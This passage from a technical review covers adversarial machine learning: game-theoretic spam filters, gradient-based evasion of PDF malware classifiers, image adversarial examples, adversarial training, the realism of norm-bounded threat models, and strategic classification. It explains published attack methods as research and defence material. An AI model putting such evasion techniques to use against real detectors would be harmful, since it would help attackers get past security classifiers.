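The deletion-trained SVM lost to the ordinary SVM more often than it won. One possible reason is that its adversary can only delete words, while the simulated sender in the Nash models added about as many words as it removed. On TREC 2007, for example, the sender in Nash logistic regression added 15.0 words to each spam and deleted 11.4.

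In a more artificial test, Brückner and colleagues measured how much performance filters lose in exchange for this protection. They trained filters on one sample of mail and had a simulated sender apply the equilibrium disguise to another. The table gives the F-measure with and without the disguise.

| Collection | Ordinary, undisguised | Nash, undisguised | Ordinary, disguised | Nash, disguised |
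|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' own mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Both filters here are forms of logistic regression. The Nash version did better against the disguise in all four collections, as expected when the sender does exactly what the model predicts. But on the provider's mail, it gained 0.013 under attack and lost 0.033 without an attack. The Nash SVM lost less on that collection, 0.016 without an attack, and gained 0.011 with one.

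The advantage over ordinary classifiers was largest for small and medium training sets and shrank as the number of training emails approached 3,200. A large email provider has far more labelled mail than that, so the results are most relevant to new filters or filters for a single person.

### Adaptation or drift

Brückner and colleagues trained their filters years after the spam in these collections was sent, so the senders could not have been adapting to them. Some of the later spam was probably a response to other filters in use at the time, which may have relied on similar words. The spam in the mailing-list collection came from a trap, an address that exists only to collect spam, so it never had to pass a filter on those lists. Products, news and legitimate mail also changed over those years.

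The tests therefore don't separate spammers' adaptation from ordinary drift. They show that a filter from these games keeps more of its accuracy as mail changes, which is useful whatever the cause. But they can't establish that spammers behaved as the model predicts, or whether it is better to assume simultaneous moves or a leader, because those two versions differ in what they assume the sender knows about the particular filter. If a classifier that models no adversary can produce the same filter as a game, as in the uneven-margins result, good accuracy on later mail is weak evidence that the game describes the sender correctly. A provider could distinguish adaptation from drift by running different filters for different groups of users and checking whether the spam sent to each group diverged.

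The same problem makes it hard to set ρ_s, the penalty on manipulation that determines how far the modeled spammer will go. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from the 2,000 emails that followed the training period, expecting these to show some of the change already. Accuracy on those emails barely depended on ρ_s, which left little basis for choosing a value, although ρ_s mattered much more on the later test mail. The researchers chose 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM because these values generally did best on the held-out emails.

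*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) tested the 2011 leader model over longer periods. The researchers combined several TREC collections into 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007, trained on the oldest 2,000, and measured accuracy year by year. They did the same with genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories, using data up to 2014. Their own leader model drops the assumptions that the sender's problem is convex and has only one solution. Its simulated sender generates new spam from a probability distribution over words, so each feature still represents the presence or absence of a word.

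On the emails, this model was generally no better than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001, and often worse, but it did better in later years. It beat the 2011 model in every year from 2003 for at least one setting of how much simulated spam to add. That comparison favors the new model, because a designer has to choose the setting before seeing the later mail. On the reviews, the 2011 model was better at every setting from 2004 to 2006, and the new one was better at every setting from 2012 to 2014. The results also varied a good deal with the algorithm's starting point. Still, one would expect early losses and later gains from a method that trains on a forecast, though this pattern is as consistent with drift as with adaptation.

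### When the attacker moves first

Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton's *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* reverses the order. The attacker first commits to a way of transforming bad inputs, then the designer sees the result and trains the best possible classifier against it. The attacker therefore looks for a transformation that will still be profitable after the designer responds.

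They simulated this with six numerical features. The attacker earned 1 when the classifier accepted an unaltered bad input, and this value fell in proportion to the size of any change. When both kinds of error were equally bad for the designer, an attacker who changed nothing earned an average of 0.19 per input. The average rose to 0.50 when changes carried no penalty, but with a penalty of 0.2 per unit of change, the attacker earned only 0.20 using the best transformation found. When flagging a good input was ten times as bad as accepting a bad one, the attacker earned 0.61 without changing anything and 0.98 when changes carried no penalty.

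Kantarcioglu and colleagues concluded that designers should choose features that are hard to alter. They preferred the sender's IP address to the words of the message, and cited reports that checking IP addresses and blocking outgoing mail from home computers had reduced spam's share of email in 2005.

Brückner and Scheffer objected that having the attacker move first contradicts the nature of the problem, since a designer who has already seen the disguise faces only an ordinary training task. Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), does study a designer who sees the future messages, though without their labels, before training. The task is then learning under covariate shift, in which the inputs in use follow a different distribution from the training inputs. The objection is strongest for a filter that stays fixed for months. If a provider can retrain within hours of a new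 campaign, a spammer has to consider what will still get through after retraining, which is the situation the attacker-first model describes.

### Faster solvers

Recent work on the leader model has mostly aimed at speed. It concentrates on a version with squared losses, in which the designer wants each prediction to match a true value y and the person supplying the data wants it to match some other value z. The best response again has a simple form. If the original prediction is p, the prediction after manipulation is

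(p + α × z) / (1 + α), where α = ‖w‖² / γ

and γ is the price of changing the data. Suppose a formula rates a wine at 5, the seller wants an 8, and α is 0.5. The manipulated rating is (5 + 4) / 1.5 = 6. Larger weights raise α and pull the rating closer to what the seller wants.

*Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) turned this game into convex problems that standard software can solve to the global optimum, which the 2011 method could not guarantee. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) rewrote the game as a search for the best-fitting point on a sphere, which avoids a slow matrix decomposition. In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) solve the spherical problem by alternating between two easy steps, solving a linear system whose matrix never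 changes and projecting back onto the sphere.

On artificial data with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, where almost all the values were zero, the faster of the 2021 methods took 342 seconds, an existing solver for the spherical version took 1.3 seconds, and the new algorithm took 0.7 seconds. With 90,000 examples, the existing solver was faster, taking 2.8 seconds while the new algorithm took 9.0. On data without many zeros, the new algorithm was only about twice as fast as the 2021 method. Wei and colleagues also used real data on wine, buildings and insurance, but they simulated what the manipulators wanted. The results show that the game is practical to solve for large problems, but not whether anyone plays it as the model assumes.

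### Measuring how far a message has moved

All of these solvers penalize a change by its squared distance, which may be the wrong measure for text. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, illustrate the difficulty with a phishing email that warns of a compromised account. They used BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each email into a list of 128 numbers. They then compared emails by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists and equals 1 when they point the same way.

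A reworded warning had a similarity of 0.992 to the original and got past the classifier. A string of random letters had a similarity of only 0.735 but fooled the classifier more thoroughly, giving the sender a loss of 0.443, compared with 0.869 for the reworded warning. A simulated spammer with no penalty or limit on changes would therefore send gibberish, unlike a real spammer.

Benfield and colleagues require each altered message to keep a minimum cosine similarity to the original, for example 0.9. This replaces the penalty for changes with a perturbation budget, measured by angle. Cosine similarity isn't convex, so the 2011 method can't use it. They therefore built a leader model that doesn't need convexity, and on average it outperformed their earlier model, which had no such limit. The designer still has to choose the minimum. They suggest estimating it from pairs of original and disguised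 messages, but a filter's designer will rarely have every earlier version of a spam message. Without such pairs, the designer must find a value by trial and error.

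## From evasion attacks to adversarial robustness

Lowd and Meek's attacks and the prediction games mostly deal with linear classifiers, and the convex methods cover only a limited family of others. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) gave an attack for any classifier that computes a smooth score, including neural networks. They thought the limits on real attackers were too complex to fit into the existing games, so they measured how quickly a given classifier fails as the attacker gains knowledge and freedom to make changes, rather than solving for the best filter.

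### Following the gradient

The attack uses the gradient of the classifier's score, a list of numbers showing how fast the score rises as each feature increases. The attacker solves

minimise g(x), subject to distance(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where g is the score, x₀ is the original malicious input and d_max is a perturbation budget. Crossing the threshold would be enough to get the input accepted, but the designer could then catch it by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore had the attacker push the score as low as the budget allows.

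The attacker takes a small step against the gradient, returns to the nearest allowed point if the step went too far, and repeats until the score stops falling. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights, which is the same everywhere, but a nonlinear classifier's gradient varies, so the attacker has to recalculate it after every step.

The descent can stall where the score is nearly flat or move into regions with no training data, where the score is unreliable. Biggio and colleagues added an optional "mimicry" term that favors inputs resembling known legitimate ones. The term makes the path less direct, which uses more of the budget, but it can move the input out of a flat region.

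They considered an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier and another who knows its type and which features it uses, but not its weights or training data. The second attacker collects similar examples, submits them to the classifier as membership queries, trains a substitute on the answers and attacks the substitute.

The main test used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files, split in half for training and testing in five ways. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, which label the objects inside a PDF. The simulated attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any, because the format allows new objects to be appended, while deleting one can corrupt the file. Each classifier's threshold was set so that it flagged 0.5% of legitimate files.

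Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. The attacker repeated the keyword whose weight helped most, usually "/Linearized", until its count reached a cap of 100, and then moved to the next. Evading an SVM with a curved boundary took somewhat more additions. Attackers with limited knowledge did only slightly worse than those with perfect knowledge, although they trained their substitute classifiers on just 100 files.

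Neural networks at first looked much more secure because their scores were almost flat far from the threshold, which stopped the plain attack after a few steps on most files. Adding the mimicry term let the attacker evade the networks far more often and removed most of their apparent advantage.

### Small changes to images

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported a similar weakness in image recognition. They looked for the smallest change r that makes a network assign an image x to a chosen wrong class:

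minimise ‖r‖, subject to the network assigning x + r to the chosen class and every pixel staying between 0 and 1

They called the results adversarial examples. In one demonstration, the network AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches, although a person could hardly tell them from the originals. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) treats "evasion attack" and "adversarial example" as two names for the same thing, with the second more common in work on images.

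The changes have to be well chosen. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced the accuracy of a small network that read handwritten digits to zero, but random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% of the images.

Some adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on different images, but the rate varied widely. Among digit classifiers, 20.3% of the examples made for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer fooled one with 100, but only 6.6% of those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one.

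Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a linear classifier with many features is enough to produce the effect. They limited the change to any single feature to at most ε, known as a maximum-norm budget. Suppose a linear classifier has the weights below, an input in the positive class has a margin of 0.3, and ε is 0.1.

| Feature | Weight | Most damaging change | Effect on the margin |
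|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

Every feature moves by the full budget in the direction that hurts most. The margin falls by 0.35, to −0.05, and the classifier now gets the input wrong. In general,

worst-case margin = original margin − ε × the sum of the absolute weights

This is the 2003 interval model with the same range for every feature. The loss grows with the number of features even though no single change gets bigger. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 pixels, so if every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 per pixel can lower the margin by 0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.92. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the effects largely cancel, and the margin typically changes by about 0.14.

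Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them to behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats the network as linear around the input and takes a single step:

perturbation = ε × the sign of each entry in the gradient of the loss

With an ε of 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, this raised a digit-recognition network's error rate to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

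The attack works, but the theory behind it assumes that a network is linear between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false. The networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

### Training on adversarial examples

A designer can use the same attack to generate training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary images and the loss on freshly attacked ones, a method now called adversarial training. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size still left an error rate of at least 86%.

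For a linear classifier with a logistic loss, training only on attacked inputs means replacing each margin with its worst-case value:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(margin − ε × the sum of the absolute weights)))

This resembles regularisation, but the penalty is inside each example's loss, so it shrinks when the classifier is confident. In the three-feature example, the attack raises the loss by 0.16 on an input with a margin of 0.3, but by only 0.001 on an input with a margin of 6.

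Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the general objective in the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the network's parameters, which the designer chooses.
- (x, y) ∼ D is an input and its true class, drawn from the population D that the network will face. E takes the average over that population.
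- S is the set of allowed perturbations. For a maximum-norm budget, it contains every δ that changes no feature by more than ε.
- L is the loss when the network receives x + δ and the correct answer is still y.
- The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most damaging δ separately for each input.
- The outer minimum is the training, which looks for the parameters that do best on average against those attacks.

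If the loss is small for every allowed perturbation, no attack within the budget succeeds. The inner maximum, the largest loss an allowed perturbation can cause, is hard to find because a neural network's loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small gradient-sign steps from a random starting point and moves the result back inside the budget whenever it leaves. They ran the search from 100,000 starting points around each of several images, and the peaks it reached all had similar heights. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher ones.

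Training then alternates between attacking a batch of images and adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the loss is smooth and the attack finds its exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

The network also has to be large enough. Small networks for recognizing digits could learn from ordinary images, but when trained against the strong attack, they gave the same answer to every image.

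For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their large network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training. The table gives its accuracy after adversarial training.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | 56.1% |
| 7 steps of projected gradient descent | 50.0% |
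| 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 7 steps against an ordinarily trained copy, then transferred | 86.0% |

Longer searches gave lower figures, so accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the true value. This has misled many researchers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. Some of these defences hide useful gradients from the attacker but leave the decision boundary as vulnerable as before, a problem Goodfellow (2018) calls gradient masking in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. The flat scores in the PDF experiment had a similar effect, although nobody had designed them as a defence.

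### What changed from the spam models

Mądry's objective describes a zero-sum game in which the designer moves first. It differs from the spam models in how it limits changes, which inputs are attacked and what the attacker wants. Globerson and Roweis had made the same three choices in 2006, but these became standard only with the work on images.

A hard limit on changes replaces the 2004 model's cost for each change. In that model, the spammer added only as many words as necessary and gave up if they cost more than delivery was worth. With a limit of five words, a message that needs six can't get through, however much its delivery is worth. The spammer may also add all five words to a message that needs only two, because the extra words cost nothing and increase the filter's error.

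The attack also extends to every input. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, give a training objective that keeps the older assumption:

the sum, over legitimate inputs, of the loss on x + the sum, over malicious inputs, of the loss on the attacker's altered version of x + a penalty on large weights

Legitimate senders change nothing here, which makes the classes easier to separate. Suppose all spam scores at least 0.8, all legitimate mail scores at most −0.8, and the budget allows any score to change by up to 1. If only spammers make changes, the lowest spam score falls to −0.2, and a threshold of −0.5 still separates the classes perfectly. If the adversary also alters legitimate mail, the highest legitimate score rises to 0.2. The classes now overlap, and no threshold can guarantee that every message is classified correctly.

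Finally, adversarial robustness assumes an attacker who wants any error, not specifically acceptance. For a spam filter, this would include someone trying to get legitimate mail flagged. With many classes, every wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, so the network has to resist a change from "cat" to "dog" as firmly as one from "cat" to "truck". Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue in *Adversaries With Incentives* that a real opponent may want only particular errors.

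The 2013 PDF attack shares features with both traditions. It sets a fixed limit on how much a file can change, but the attacker changes only malicious files and wants them accepted.

### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues argued that most research on defences had become disconnected from security. They found well over fifty papers that used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may make only a change with a small norm. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

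Their examples show why attackers usually have more freedom. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers who want to see the fight will put up with obvious changes. A spammer who sends an advertisement as an image can design it from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. Researchers often cite altered stop signs that fool self-driving cars, but a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

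A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes many pixel values by a large amount. Li and Vorobeychik make a related objection for text, that a norm counts the words that change but doesn't measure how easily a spammer can replace one word with a synonym.

In malware, the altered file still has to run. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, point out that an attacker can calculate an ideal list of features without knowing how to write a program that has them. Adding a piece of code to change one feature may change others as a side effect. They propose that any realistic attack should specify:

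- which changes the attacker can make automatically
- which functions of the original must survive, and how to test them
- what would make the result look plausible to a human inspector
- which simple clean-up steps, such as removing unused code, the changes must withstand

An earlier attack on Android malware detectors fails the last test. It added entries such as permissions to an app's manifest, the file that declares what the app may do. A program that looks for unused permissions can remove them.

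Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that transplants working code into malicious apps. They tested it on a collection of about 170,000 Android apps and evaded both DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, and a version hardened against evasion. Each altered app took a few minutes on average to produce. They found that a cap on the number of changed features is less relevant here than in work on images. An attacker has little reason to limit the changes if the extra code doesn't break the app or look suspicious.

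Another objection is that real attackers use simpler methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report abundant evidence of such methods defeating machine learning systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends this objection to network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it, and many of its features constrain one another. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented "real-world" attacks and finds that some were demonstrations by academics and others would not have served a real attacker's goals.

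This evidence is weaker for attacks that nobody has detected. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that a real attacker without gradients might try random changes and keep the best ones, which amounts to a similar attack with a less efficient search. On this view, gradients let a designer quickly find weaknesses that others could find slowly. This supports using gradients for testing, but it doesn't show that small norms are the right limit on an attacker's changes.

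The main defence of norms is that they were meant as a convenience for research, not a description of real attackers. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, called them "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. Testing a classifier on arbitrary images requires someone to label each one, but an attacked image that stays close enough to a labelled image can keep the same label, so the test can run automatically. Goodfellow therefore wanted the budget to be as large as possible without changing the true class, and considered it a misconception that the aim was to make changes invisible.

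Researchers widely agree that a norm budget does not realistically describe most attackers. They still disagree about how useful a good score on the test bed is elsewhere. Making a network resist small pixel changes solves a hard technical problem, but a malware detector trained in the same way has no guarantee against transplanted code, which lies outside the budget.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

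The usual benchmark is RobustBench, which tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models listed there with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model for each image dataset under a maximum-norm budget. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

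| Images and budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 32% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 16% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack has risen from Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% to 75.28%, with the same limit on the size of the attacker's changes and a harder test, AutoAttack. The best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images when an attacker can make only tiny changes.

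The last column follows a suggestion of Goodfellow's. A robust model is worth using only if attacks are common enough to make up for its extra errors on ordinary inputs. If the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the break-even share is

loss of ordinary accuracy / (loss of ordinary accuracy + robust model's accuracy under attack)

For CIFAR-10, this is 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28), or about 7%. In 2018, Goodfellow made a similar comparison for an ImageNet defence and got 7.1%. The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that the choice of model doesn't affect how often people attack it. An easily fooled model may attract more attacks, which would favour the robust model.

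Some of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared only models with the same design, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older and weaker models, but no model on the list matched the best ordinary classifier.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss recent progress. Researchers still publish new defences and test them in the same way. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports higher accuracy under AutoAttack and a modest drop in accuracy on unaltered images, which it describes as a common trade-off.

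Testing defences against a fixed set of attacks makes their scores comparable, but a real attacker can adapt to the particular defence. Researchers have found that filters protecting language models also often do well against known attacks but much worse against attackers who adapt to the filter.

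## Strategic classification: decision rules that expect to be gamed

Work on adversarial robustness assumes an opponent who gains whenever the classifier makes a mistake. A college applicant, by contrast, only wants to get in, and the college also wants to admit the applicant if they are a good student. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt and colleagues model such people with a game in which the applicant knows the decision rule and changes some features to be accepted, unless the change would take more effort or money than acceptance is worth.

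Hardt and colleagues open with the example of the number of books in a student's home. This number is highly correlated with success at school, so a program that predicts which applicants will do well would give it a lot of weight. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the school counts them can fill an attic with books nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, and they don't regard it as cheating. The parents have broken no rule, but the unread books haven't made their child a better student.

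The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*). The familiar version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this version to Keith Hoskin, who reworded the original, and Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular.

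Neither version covers how far a measure will deteriorate, which depends on how hard the measure is to change. Parents can buy 50 books in an afternoon but can't improve a child's exam results so easily. Hardt and colleagues include this difficulty in their model, so that a designer can calculate how much gaming to expect.

The usual defence is to keep the rule secret, as credit-scoring companies do. Hardt and colleagues object that secrets leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers did. The law also requires transparency in some areas. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume that the rule is public and ask how accurate it can be, though they accept that the answer may sometimes be a reason to keep it secret.

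### How applicants respond to a published rule

The model is a leader-follower game. The first player, Jury, publishes a rule f, where f(x) is +1 if the rule accepts someone with features x and −1 if it doesn't. The second player, Contestant, stands for everyone who is subject to the rule. Changing features from x to y costs c(x, y), and each person chooses the y with the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

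Acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. As in the 2004 spam model, anyone the rule wouldn't otherwise accept makes the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance, if it is worth the cost. Here, that means the cost must be less than 2. At a cost of exactly 2, the person would gain nothing and makes no change.

Let Δ(x) stand for the features that someone with original features x ends up presenting, and h(x) for that person's true class. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x). The rule sees the altered features, but Hardt and colleagues measure its accuracy against the original ones, because buying books doesn't make a student more able. The highest payoff that any rule could achieve is the strategic optimum:

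OPT = the maximum, over all rules f, of P[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

This can be well below 100%. If ability showed up only in a feature that anyone could change without effort, no published rule could use that feature.

Jury doesn't know h or the make-up of the population, so it has to learn from labelled examples collected before anyone games the rule. Both players know the cost function. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) calls this a limiting assumption that most of the literature still makes.

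### Separable costs

The main result applies to separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c2(y) − c1(x))

Here c2(y) is the cost of presenting features y, and c1(x) is how much of that cost a person with features x has already covered. If each book costs 1/25, both functions equal the number of books divided by 25. Going from 50 books to 100 costs 4 − 2 = 2, and going from 100 to 50 costs nothing. Hardt and colleagues also require that everyone have at least one option that costs nothing, such as keeping their current features.

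With several features, the simplest separable cost is linear. Each feature has a cost per unit, and the cost of a move is the total for the new features minus the total for the old ones, or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose a school also counts music lessons, at a cost of 1/10 each. A student with 100 books and no lessons has a total of 4, as does a student with 40 lessons and no books, so either can switch to the other's features at zero cost. This is a strong assumption, since a family can't exchange used books for music lessons, but the result depends on it.

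### Why one threshold is enough

Suppose the school publishes a rule that accepts only students with at least 100 books and at least 10 lessons. The cheapest features that satisfy it have a price of 4 + 1 = 5. Any student whose features are worth more than 3 can satisfy the rule for less than 2, whatever their mix of books and lessons. The student with 40 lessons and no books gets in by paying 1. The rule therefore accepts exactly the same people as a simpler one that requires features with a total price of at least 5.

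The same reasoning works for any rule and any separable cost:

1. A person with features x ends up accepted if some accepted y has c2(y) − c1(x) < 2.
2. The easiest y to reach is the cheapest one the rule accepts. If its price is s, everyone with c1(x) > s − 2 gets in, and nobody else does.
3. Two rules with the same s therefore accept the same people after gaming, even if they look completely different on paper.
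4. Jury loses nothing by considering only rules of the form "accept y if c2(y) is at least s", which leaves a single number to choose.

Jury can accept the people whose original features are worth more than some amount by publishing a threshold 2 higher than that amount. In the version with only books, acceptance is worth 2 and each book costs 1/25, so a student can buy up to 50 books without losing overall. Suppose students truly qualify if they have more than 100 books. The table compares a school that publishes this cut-off unchanged, accepting anyone with at least 101 books, with one that raises it to 150.

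| Books at home | Qualified? | Published cut-off of 101 | Published cut-off of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | Would need 61 books, not accepted | Would need 110, not accepted |
| 60 | No | Buys 41 for 1.64, accepted | Would need 90, not accepted |
| 100 | No | Buys 1 for 0.04, accepted | Would need 50 for 2.00, not accepted |
| 110 | Yes | Accepted | Buys 40 for 1.60, accepted |
| 160 | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |

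The lower cut-off lets in every unqualified student with 52 to 100 books. The higher one gets every decision right, but qualified students with 101 to 149 books have to buy more.

Hennessy and Goodhart derived a similar correction for rules that predict a number, such as a credit score, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a prediction rises by 2 for each unit of some feature, and changing the feature by *a* units costs 2*a*². Everyone then raises the feature by 0.5, which raises every prediction by 1, so the statistician can cancel the effect by subtracting 1 from the formula's constant term. In this model everyone games by the same amount, while in the school example only students within 50 books of the cut-off buy any. If the cost depends on the percentage change in a feature instead, the statistician has to reduce the feature's weight.

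### Learning the threshold from examples

With m labelled examples, Jury can find the best threshold on the training data by trying at most m + 1 values. For each candidate s, Jury assumes everyone with c1(x) > s − 2 will get in and counts how many of the resulting decisions would be wrong. The count changes only when s − 2 passes an example's c1 value, so Jury doesn't need to check the values in between.

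Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a single fixed target h, the chosen threshold has an accuracy within ε of the strategic optimum, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whenever

2 × √(ln(m + 1) / m) + √(ln(2/δ) / (8m)) ≤ ε/8

About 400,000 examples are enough to come within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. This figure comes from a worst-case proof, and a designer could usually estimate one threshold from far fewer. The condition doesn't depend on the number of features or the complexity of h. A second version of the theorem covers a school that reuses its records for other purposes, such as recruiting basketball players. It holds for a whole class of targets at once, but requires more examples if the class is complex.

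The theorem even covers concepts so hard to learn that no efficient algorithm can find an accurate rule for them, even with plenty of data. Hardt and colleagues call this surprising, and they say that people's changes to their own features "smooth out" the difficulty.

Suppose the qualified students were those with an even number of books. An ordinary classifier could learn this pattern perfectly, but once the school published it, anyone with an odd number could buy one more book for 0.04. If even and odd numbers are equally common at every level, no published rule can do much better than 50% accuracy, and the algorithm matches that. A pattern that was harder to learn would be just as useless to the school. The algorithm avoids the hard learning problem because solving it would bring no benefit. A result close to the strategic optimum may still be a poor one.

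*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) expresses this in terms of the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can sort in every possible way. It is a standard measure of how much data is needed to learn a rule from that class. With separable costs and equal rewards for acceptance, the VC dimension after gaming is at most 1, even if the school can choose from every conceivable rule. This is because any rule that accepts the student with the lower c1 also accepts the other, so the rules can't sort two students in every possible way. The paper also shows that the dimension is still at most 2 if people differ in how much they want acceptance, or if some would rather not be accepted.

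### When costs are not separable

Under a separable cost function, a move and its reverse can't both have a positive cost. If buying 50 books costs something, getting rid of them must be free. Ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so the theorem doesn't cover people whose cost depends on how far they move.

Hardt and colleagues extended the algorithm to people who can choose the lowest-cost of k methods of gaming, each with its own separable cost function. Jury sets one threshold per method, and a person has to meet all of them. With m examples, trying every combination of thresholds takes on the order of m^k steps, or about a billion for 1,000 examples and three methods. Any cost function on a finite population can be written in this form, but it may need as many methods as there are pairs of possible feature lists.

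They also proved that no efficient algorithm can handle every metric, unless P = NP. A metric is a cost that is the same in both directions and never higher for a direct move than for a detour. The proof uses a population in which every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5, and people will make only the moves that cost 1.5. A classifier that accepts one set of features therefore also accepts everyone who can reach those features for 1.5, qualified or not.

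By choosing who can reach what, Hardt and colleagues encoded 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. It consists of a list of clauses, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it, and the task is to satisfy them all without contradiction. Take a list of three clauses. The population has a qualified group for each pair of clauses and an unqualified group for each way of satisfying a clause. Jury can let in a qualified group only by accepting features that two unqualified groups can also reach, one from each clause in the pair. (A very large unqualified group makes it too harmful to accept the qualified groups' own features.)

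Each qualified group counts for 2 and each unqualified group for 5/3. Accepting all three qualified groups gains 6. If Jury can do this while accepting only three unqualified groups, one per clause, it loses 5, for a net gain of 1. With a fourth, the loss is 6.67, and Jury would do better to accept nobody. Three are enough only if the corresponding choices don't contradict one another and so solve the 3-SAT problem. An algorithm that could find the best rule could therefore solve 3-SAT.

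The problem remains hard even if Jury knows everyone's true class, so the difficulty comes from designing the rule, not from a lack of data. But the theorem concerns algorithms whose distance from the optimum must shrink as the population grows. It doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that always comes within, say, one percentage point of the optimum.

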